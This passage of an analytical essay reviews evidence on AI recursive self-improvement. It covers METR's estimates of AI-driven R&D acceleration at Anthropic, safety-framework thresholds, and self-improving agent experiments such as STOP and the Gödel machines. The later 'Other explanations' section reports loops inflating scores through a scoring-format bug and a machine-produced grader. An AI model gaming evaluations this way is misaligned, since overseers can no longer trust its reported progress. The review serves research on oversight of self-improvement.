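The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent *β* is above zero, because good ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the amount of labour is proportional to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is therefore proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), which rises with *A* if *λ* is greater than *β*.

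On Burtsev's logarithmic scale, *λ* is the realised gain and *β* is the hardening, so the feedback ratio *R* is *λ*/*β*. An estimate of *λ*/*β* from past research therefore gives the ratio we would have after full automation. Today's ratio is different because people still do part of the work.

The published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, obtained about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central value of 1.2. A range that wide is weak evidence of whether improvements would compound, even if one accepts the central value.

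*λ*/*β* is hard to estimate partly because researchers disagree on what counts as research input. When efficiency and input both grow at steady rates, *λ*/*β* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Suppose efficiency triples every year. If input means the number of researchers, and that number doubles every year, the estimate is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. But researchers also need computers for their experiments. If the combined input quadruples every year, the estimate is ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.8. The estimate can therefore be well above or well below the threshold, depending on how input is measured.

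Steady growth also makes it hard to estimate *λ* and *β* separately, since a wide range of pairs fits the data equally well. Almost all of the historical data comes from human researchers, and large numbers of AI researchers might duplicate one another's work either more or less than people do. Burtsev considers the existing data insufficient to separate the recursive gain, the surviving fraction and the hardening.

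### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

A more direct method is to study a company whose researchers already use AI heavily, most easily by asking them. In a survey by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, participants said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and its speed by 3 times. They put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. These answers concern the recursive gain *a*, because they describe how AI affects a person's work, but not whether that work leads to better AI.

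METR gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. It objected more strongly to a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report. In a review of that report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied the rate of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

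The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

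METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

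Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The public estimate is sensitive to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when it included more recent internal models.

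If the doubling is real, it still doesn't show that the feedback ratio is above 1. To see why, add steady growth in staff and computing to Burtsev's model, so that research productivity rises at a rate *n* for reasons other than AI. Without feedback, progress settles at the speed *n*/*σ*, where the growth in resources just offsets the growing difficulty. With a realised gain of *χa* below *σ*, it settles at *n*/(*σ* − *χa*). That is faster by a factor of

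1/(1 − *R*).

With a ratio of 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that speed. A speed-up of 1.3 would correspond to a ratio of 0.23, and one of 3 to a ratio of 0.67. If the ratio is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until the ratio falls. METR's figure is consistent both with a laboratory where feedback has permanently doubled the speed of progress and with one where the acceleration has only just begun.

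We could distinguish them by seeing whether progress speeds up again over the coming year without a matching increase in resources. METR's findings lean towards further acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent this over the next year, and Mowshowitz reports that it saw no strong diminishing returns. This suggests that the hardening *σ* hasn't risen enough to cancel the gains so far. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

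The speed-up also gives a rough idea of the surviving fraction *χ*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation has these steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
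2. Better algorithms take both labour and computers for experiments. If the two are equally important, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 30% of a tenfold increase, so roughly 70% of the gain in labour does not reach the models. An earlier online post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates that engineers worked 1.6 times as fast with AI, but that overall progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. On the same scale, the gain in overall progress was 30% to 39% of the gain in engineering speed, which is a similar proportion.

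The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations assume that labour is only one of several inputs to progress. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to the calculated 10, but METR's own work shows that such reports are unreliable. If computing power for experiments is the main bottleneck, the surviving fraction might also fall as AI labour grows, because demand for experiments would grow faster than the capacity to run them.

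### Skill at choosing experiments

When computing power is scarce, a researcher can make up for the shortage by choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposed each experiment and interpreted the result. The same second model always wrote and ran the code, so that differences in programming ability wouldn't affect the comparison. Each run could use a single H100, a processor used for AI, for up to 40 hours, and could last no more than 120 hours in total.

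The researchers also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding model and limits, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the computing time has a multiplier of 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs on each task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

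This study comes closer than the surveys to measuring the recursive gain *a* in the form that Burtsev's model requires. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the multiplier with each model's general ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before. Each extra point therefore came with about 16% more efficiency in experiments, up from about 4.5%. If this carried over to real laboratories, *a* would have more than tripled for this part of research.

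TasteVal's results may not carry over to frontier research. Each task came with a quick, reliable score, which frontier researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. Frontier research also runs on thousands of processors at once, while TasteVal used one. And the benchmark doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on.

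The models' final scores relative to the experts' have grown more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have improved much more at reaching an expert's result quickly than at going beyond it, possibly because progress within each task gets harder past that point.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had new ideas. They had another model classify 540 final submissions, and it found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods, and 8% modified a known method. The current trend may still slow if further progress depends on ideas that neither group produced in 40 hours of computing.

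TasteVal can't determine the other two terms of the ratio. None of the improvements went into a successor, so the study couldn't measure *χ*. It also couldn't measure *σ*, which concerns how much harder the next problem becomes after someone solves the last one, because the tasks stayed the same for every model. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better experimental judgement alone could drive a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it depends on the forecasting model's assumptions about the missing terms.

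### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI companies have had to choose thresholds without knowing these quantities. Their safety frameworks state which capabilities would call for stronger precautions. Some of the thresholds for self-improvement are based on observed effects on research, and others on what a model can do in tests.

Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July 2026, bases its threshold on an observed effect. By Cotra's account, a model meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

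OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave two alternative criteria for its highest self-improvement threshold. The first was an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, which people could test for. The second was an observed effect, in which a full generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) likewise had one threshold for AI progress well above historical rates and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

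None of these thresholds is a feedback ratio of 1. A laboratory with a steady ratio of 0.5 would reach Anthropic's twofold speed-up without its improvements compounding. Because improvements compound slowly at first, a laboratory might be well short of that speed-up just after its ratio passed 1. A safety policy can still reasonably watch for a twofold speed-up, since fast progress leaves people less time to respond whether or not it compounds.

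Tests can give an earlier warning, but a model that passes them may have little effect on research if the surviving fraction is low. A test for full automation can also come too late. In its review of the February report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. Ord suggests that governments might require developers to report their current generation times, especially for training.

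It takes time to establish effects by observation, and AI research continues meanwhile. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date, nearly four months before the review appeared.

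## Experiments on what a model needs to improve itself

Some improvement loops are small enough to rerun with models of different ability, whereas nobody can rerun a year of Anthropic's research with a weaker model to see if the improvements would still come. If only the stronger models improve in the same small loop, there may be a threshold somewhere between them and the weaker ones.

### An improver that works on itself

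STaR (2022) was an early method for training a language model on its own reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for problems with known answers, then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) credits STaR with showing that models can learn to solve harder problems this way. However, the method needs known answers, and it improves the model but not the training procedure.

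STOP improves a program that calls a language model, while the model itself stays the same. The seed program, called an improver, takes a program and a way to score it, asks the model for better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. Since the improver is also a program, it can take its own code as input. A new improver's score is how well it improves solutions to some other task.

In the main experiment, that task was to discover a hidden rule. Each example was a string of ten bits, labeled by whether the bits in certain secret positions contained an odd number of ones, and a few of the labels were wrong. The average score on new instances of the task rose with GPT-4 over one to three rounds of self-improvement, across five runs. The average fell with GPT-3.5, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. It also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model, but more slowly, partly because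 most of Mixtral's edits were harmless changes such as better documentation.

This suggests a threshold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not in skill at the task. Before any self-improvement, the improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored lower mainly because it wrote more complex solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 was worse at editing the improver. Its ideas were mostly reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. One of its strategies replaced text at random in a small share of lines, which often left the short task solution intact but broke the longer improver.

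An improver that GPT-4 produced in the fourth round also beat the seed improver on all five new tasks that Zelikman and colleagues tried, but the margins varied widely. On a logic puzzle, the score rose from 21% with the seed improver to 75% with the later one. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

Zelikman and colleagues doubted that STOP would work consistently with any open-weight model of the time. They thought a stronger scaffold and a larger budget might offset some of a weaker model's limitations.

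### Writing improvements and using them

STOP can't separate the ability to write a better scaffold from the ability to work well inside one, because the same model does both. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the two jobs to different models. An agent attempts a batch of tasks. A second model, the writer, reads the record and edits the agent's "skills", written instructions for particular kinds of work. On one benchmark, it can also edit the agent's prompts and memory. The agent then attempts the next batch with the new scaffold. Every pair of models starts from the same scaffold and has the same budget for updates.

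A model's ability made little difference to how useful its updates were. Lin and colleagues had seven models write updates and averaged the resulting gains across three agents. The best and worst writers were at most 3.1 percentage points apart on each of the three benchmarks. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, did best on SkillsBench, a set of tasks from many fields. Its updates raised scores by 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for updates by Claude Opus 4.6. If writing useful updates of this kind requires a minimum ability, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters already has it.

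The agents' gains differed much more. The table gives their scores before any updates and their gains, in percentage points, with the best of three writers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified: start | Gain | SkillsBench: start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
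| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 | 25.6 | 5.8 |

On the programming tasks, the agents of middling strength gained most. Lin and colleagues attribute the weakest agent's small gain to its failure to use what the writer gave it. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened at least one skill in 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When it did open one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

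The evidence for a threshold in the ability to follow long instructions is weak. On SkillsBench, the weakest agent gained exactly as much as the strongest. The scores are consistent with a set of 86 tasks, in which case a gain of 5.8 points is only five tasks, and taking the best of three writers favours lucky results. How large a gain looks also depends on the scale. On the programming tasks, Qwen3-32B gained few points but more than doubled its score.

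Limited room to improve doesn't fully explain why the strongest models gained little. Opus 4.6 failed about three-quarters of the SkillsBench tasks before the updates, yet it gained much less than Haiku 4.5.

A change in the scaffold can decide whether a loop works. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a loop of this kind raised a Claude Haiku agent's score on C++ tasks from 11.1% to 22.2%. When the researchers installed a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code before the loop began, the score fell to 9.3% instead. The run records suggest that the tool took up steps and attention that would otherwise have gone into better working rules. The model was the same in both cases, so any minimum level of model ability for this loop depends on which tools come with the scaffold.

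### Judging one's own answers

A model that trains on its own answers without an answer key can improve only if it accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested which models can do something close to this. They had each model answer every question, taken from school and competition mathematics, 128 times and then judge all its answers. They measured the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers the model kept minus the accuracy of all its answers.

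For the smallest models, including Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters and Llama-2 with seven billion, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every method of judging answers. These models got some questions right but couldn't identify which of their answers were correct. Song and colleagues conclude that self-improvement requires a minimal ability to reason and follow instructions.

With a suitable method of judging answers, the gap among larger models, measured as a share of the room for improvement, rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. The gap in percentage points showed no such trend. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time on a question and the answers it accepts are right 70% of the time, the gap is 10 percentage points, or a quarter of the 40 points available.

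The minimum depended on how answers were judged. When models only labelled each answer correct or incorrect, some mid-sized models, such as Qwen-1.5 with 32 billion parameters, had no positive gap. When they explained their verdict first, every medium and large model had one. The gap was also larger when a stronger model judged a weaker model's answers than when the weaker model judged its own.

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, an initially positive gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, and the answers became less varied. The gap shrank at least as fast in larger models as in smaller ones, so more training compute raised the starting gap but didn't increase the number of useful rounds.

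### Two models of the same size

A model needs less skill at judging its own answers when it has a reliable outside verifier, but models still differ in how much they learn. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

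Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores and went through 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each problem. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning failing approaches, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. Greater size alone wasn't enough to produce them, since even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely abandoned an approach.

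To test whether the habits caused the difference, they first trained Llama on a small set of examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show the habits. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better under the same reinforcement learning. Three further tests helped to rule out other causes:

- Examples with no reasoning in them left Llama at about 30% to 35%.
- So did examples padded with meaningless text to the same length, so longer answers weren't enough.
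- Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones.

Llama also caught up after further training on 8.3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text. A larger Qwen model had selected this text and rewritten it to show the habits. Training on similar text without the habits helped little.

The minimum in this experiment therefore depended on how the model reasoned, rather than on its size or starting score, and a little training got Llama past it. Gandhi and colleagues didn't establish how often a habit must appear before reinforcement learning can strengthen it, so the experiment doesn't quantify the minimum. Llama also needed outside help from stronger models, which wrote the examples and the mathematical text. Gandhi and colleagues expect other habits to matter for other tasks.

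### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine build a family tree of coding agents. An agent edits a copy of its own code, and the machine tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the tree. The Darwin machine more often selects high-scoring agents to build on, while the Huxley machine more often selects agents whose descendants score well.

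The choice matters because a good coding agent doesn't always produce good descendants. Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley machine, compared agents' own scores with the best score among their descendants. Using the Darwin machine's scores, they found a correlation of only 0.29 on SWE-bench Verified tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The Huxley machine's method, which pools the results of descendants, gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 after they removed the results that would have revealed the answer. Skill at the task therefore seems a poor scale for setting a threshold, at least among agents that use the same model and differ only in their code. The correlation might be higher across models with a wider range of ability.

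Wang and colleagues also started both machines from the same agent and allowed each 800 test runs. The starting agent solved 24 of 60 tasks, the Darwin machine's best agent solved 32, and the Huxley machine's best agent solved 34. Each machine chose its best agent by its results on those 60 tasks, so luck may account for part of the gain, and a difference of two tasks is weak evidence about which machine is better. The Huxley machine's clearer advantage was that it used less than half as much processor time as the Darwin machine.

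The main control tested the improved agent on different tasks. In a longer run of 8,000 tests, the Huxley machine raised accuracy on the full set of 500 tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark, excluding any in the first set, the improved agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the agent it started from. The gain was 8.2 percentage points on the first set and 5.3 on the unseen tasks, so most of it remained.

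None of these runs changed the weights of a language model. In the 60-task comparison, GPT-5 edited the code and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks, so the editing model was stronger than the one whose scores improved. With open-weight models, the search also raised accuracy on Polyglot from 20.3% to 30.5%. Every model combination that Wang and colleagues ran through the full loop improved, so if there is a minimum, it lies below all of them.

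SWE-bench Verified has since stopped being a useful measure. OpenAI reached that conclusion in February, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws affect the scores more than the gains, since the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests. But a better scaffold might raise the score partly by helping a model reproduce solutions it remembers. Wang and colleagues also tested their agent on a more recent benchmark, where it scored 27.0%, above the previous best of 24.7%. But they used a newer model for that test, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

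### Letting the evaluator improve

In both of those machines, the tests stay the same throughout. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets part of the evaluation change. Its machine develops both coding agents and agents that review code, and the current reviewer's verdicts help decide which coding agents to build on. The reviewer stays fixed for a period while the machine develops challengers. A challenger replaces it only by doing better on a fixed set of code changes that already have verdicts. The machine then deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer, because they are no longer comparable with new ones.

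Iacob and colleagues ran the Red Queen machine and a version of the Huxley machine on DeepSWE, a newer programming benchmark, with GPT-6 Astra set to reason only briefly on each task. The model passed 68.8% of the held-out tasks in a standard scaffold. The Huxley version raised this to 75.0%, then did not improve for the rest of its run. The Red Queen machine had about the same score after the same amount of search, but it continued to improve and reached 82.1%.

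The point at which improvement stopped therefore depended on the evaluator, even though the model was the same. The model's weights, the code that ran the search, the programming tests and the human verdicts used to choose reviewers all stayed fixed. The experiment doesn't locate a minimum either, because Iacob and colleagues didn't run the DeepSWE loop with weaker models.

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) extends HyperAgents with something closer to introspection. The program predicts how a proposed change will affect its results on each task, and can revise the change before testing it. It then uses the actual results to improve its predictions. Across four fields, including programming and the grading of mathematics, it did better than HyperAgents, with average performance up to 46% higher. The advantage remained when both were allowed the same amount of computation.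 This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that predicting one's own behaviour helps with self-improvement, but not their conjecture that self-improvement can't last without such prediction, because HyperAgents also improves.

### Research without a score

All the loops so far work on tasks whose results can be scored. Chen and colleagues find in their survey that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the verifier is strongest. They rank proof checkers as the strongest verifiers and a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest. Much of AI research is near the weak end, because a test suite can't check the choice of a research question.

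Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work in August in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents that used Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and processors for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission.

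Both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and began with ideas much like those of the human authors. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

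The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think AI may be better at judging papers than at writing them, and that training could exploit this gap. However, they can't tell whether the reviewer would recognise a good paper, because it never saw one. In terms of the theorem on noisy verifiers, they have some evidence of how often the reviewer accepts bad work, but none of how often it accepts good work.

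A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in a different scaffold, reproduced nearly all the failures. If self-improvement requires producing research at this level, both models seem to fall below the minimum, although two papers are a small sample and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Stronger models have come out since, including GPT-6 Astra, which the Red Queen machine used. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much is raising a score that someone has already defined. If most of it has a score, as the tasks in TasteVal did, models could improve themselves a great deal without being able to do open-ended research.

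The Red Queen machine seems to do better at writing papers, but only AI reviewers judged them. A panel of four accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers by its best writer, compared with 21.8% for the Huxley version. Individual reviewers accepted from 5% to 86% of the Red Queen writer's papers.

### Other explanations

Several of these results look like thresholds in ability but might have other causes. One possible cause is all-or-nothing scoring, which makes a steady rise in ability look like a jump. Suppose an edit has ten parts and works only if all ten are right. If the model gets each part right 80% of the time, 11% of its edits work. At 90% the share is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. Zelikman and colleagues mention research on sudden jumps in ability as a partial explanation for the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

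Such a jump can still be a real threshold for the self-improvement loop. If a failed edit does as much harm as a working one does good, more than half of the edits must work. If an edit has ten parts that must all be correct, the model must get each part right about 93% of the time. With a hundred parts, it must do so 99.3% of the time. A model might therefore fail with large edits and succeed with small ones.

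Scores can also rise without a matching gain in ability. In one early version of STOP, an edited program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%. Song and colleagues found that training can raise a benchmark score just by teaching a model the required answer format. On mathematical proofs, three AI graders gave the Red Queen machine's best agent 4.33 out of 7 and a system designed by people 4.07. But the same machine had produced one of the graders, and without that grader the agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

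Another possibility is that a loop only draws out ability the model already has. When the weights stay fixed, every gain comes from using the same model better. On DeepSWE, the Red Queen scaffold raised the pass rate by 13.3 points with brief reasoning. When GPT-6 Astra reasoned at length, it passed 83.0% of the tasks in the standard scaffold and 85.7% in the evolved one, a gain of 2.7 points. This suggests that longer reasoning could have supplied most of the gain from the search, though at a higher cost per task.

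Gandhi and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. Examples with wrong answers couldn't have taught Llama how to solve the problems, so it probably knew the arithmetic already and lacked a way of using it. Zhang and colleagues say it is contested whether gains of this kind do more than draw out ability the model already has. Such gains still count as self-improvement on a stated measure, but a loop that can only draw out existing ability will stop producing them when there is none left to draw out. To test whether a gain goes beyond existing ability, researchers could give the original model many more attempts at the problems that only the improved version solves and see whether it ever solves them.

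The experiments may also be too short to show whether improvement has stopped or only paused. STOP's main results, for example, cover only a few rounds. If one edit in a hundred would help, a program that tries 50 edits has a 61% chance of finding none that do. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence would take 299 failures in a row.

Most loops soon stop improving, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that current models are below a fundamental threshold. The Red Queen result is evidence against this, because the same model improved beyond the point where a loop with a fixed evaluator had stopped. In the Countdown experiment, Qwen's rapid improvement began at around step 30. If Gandhi and colleagues had stopped at step 25, Qwen and Llama would have looked much more alike. Similarly, a run of 250 steps can't rule out a similar change in Llama at step 1,000.

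## Can the minimum only be found by experiment?

Experiments on small loops haven't located a minimum, but they may still be the only way to find one. The case for this view has four premises:

1. A proof is about a model of a program, and only observation can establish whether a physical system fits the model.
2. The axioms would have to describe the program's environment, which nobody can describe fully.
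3. Nobody can foresee what some programs will do except by running them.
4. Whether improvements compound depends on facts about the world, such as how quickly research gets harder.

All four are true in some form, and together they make it very unlikely that proof alone will find the minimum for a real system. But the conclusion that *only* experiment can find it also depends on proof contributing nothing.

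### Proofs are about models

This premise comes from a dispute about program verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare wrote that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text alone. The philosopher James Fetzer replied in 1988, in *Program verification*, that they could not. He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and what people know about physical systems comes from evidence, which is never conclusive. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

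Something like this happened to lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote in the programming language Lean, along with a machine-checked proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how another AI agent attacked the program with malformed files for about 19 hours. The proof had assumed that the runtime, the underlying code that every Lean program relies on, worked correctly, but the agent found a serious memory error in it. To make room for *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. A tiny file could list its size as 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number the runtime could handle, and adding 24 made the total wrap around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes for data that could be far longer.

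Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot, while Anthropic's genuine proof is 13 million lines long.

Both cases support Fetzer's premise, but the premise applies to all applied mathematics. Barwise pointed out in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that a theorem about the world always depends on its axioms being true or its model fitting the world, and that usually neither can be proved. People still have good reason to trust a theorem when its model has predicted well. One of Barwise's readers gave the example of a satellite, whose position people can predict very accurately without claiming to have proved it. Computers are easier to model than most things because people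 built them to follow a mathematical description.

The two sides may have disagreed less than they seemed to. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter replying to Fetzer, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. In a later online exchange, Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

The lean-zip proofs were useful. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. The only other bug was a crash in the unverified code that reads file headers. For a theorem about self-improvement, the assumption that the computer behaves as modeled is probably one of the safer ones.

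### Nobody can describe the whole environment

Barwise thought the environment was a much bigger problem than the computer. Many faults in working software come from situations the designers didn't anticipate, rather than from programming errors. A full proof that a system does its job would need a model of its users, including what they believe about the program. He wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

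A self-improving program is harder still, because its successors may face environments that the designers never saw. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, raised this objection to proof-based designs, telling Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, that "we cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity." Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, add that even a perfect proof would show only that an edit serves the utility function the designers wrote down, which may be flawed. They also think research has focused too much on how to judge a proposed edit and too little on where good edits come from.

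Their alternative is experience-based AI, which makes many small changes and keeps the ones that work. In a talk, Steunebrink (2017) said a self-modification should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, had already built a system of this kind. Their co-authors included Steunebrink and also Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine. The system starts from a small seed program and accumulates models, small pieces of code that predict what will follow from an event or action. It changes itself as follows:

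- When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, it writes a new model of what it has just observed.
- The new model starts with a low reliability rating, so it has little effect until evidence builds up in its favour.
- If a model leads to bad results, the system deletes it and tries several replacements.

No step requires a proof or a search through possible programs. The system can't rewrite the part that manages its goals.

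Nivel and colleagues tested a version called S1 on interviews about recycling. S1 watched two people talk for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns of conversation that used a vocabulary of 100 words. It was given no grammar, but it then took either role in an interview with a person, and the researchers found no mistakes in its word order, gestures or timing.

This is good evidence that a program can learn a complicated task from a small seed, but the sessions lasted only tens of minutes. At 400 turns an hour, a half-hour session has about 200 turns, and a program with a 1% chance of error on each turn would have a 13% chance of making none. Flawless interviews also aren't proof that S1 had become better at learning. Nivel and colleagues admit that the system's edits would be useless if its environment were too deceptive or gave it too little information, and that they hadn't yet shown the method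 could scale up. S1 learned only when something unexpected happened, and it couldn't run experiments to find hidden causes.

Experience-based design needs assumptions too. Nivel and colleagues assume that the environment stays regular for long enough to reveal its patterns. That is much weaker than a full description, but a theorem can also start from weak premises. Suppose a program tests an edited version of itself on 10,000 tasks, drawn at random from all the tasks it will face. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured success rate is more than two percentage points above the true one is at most

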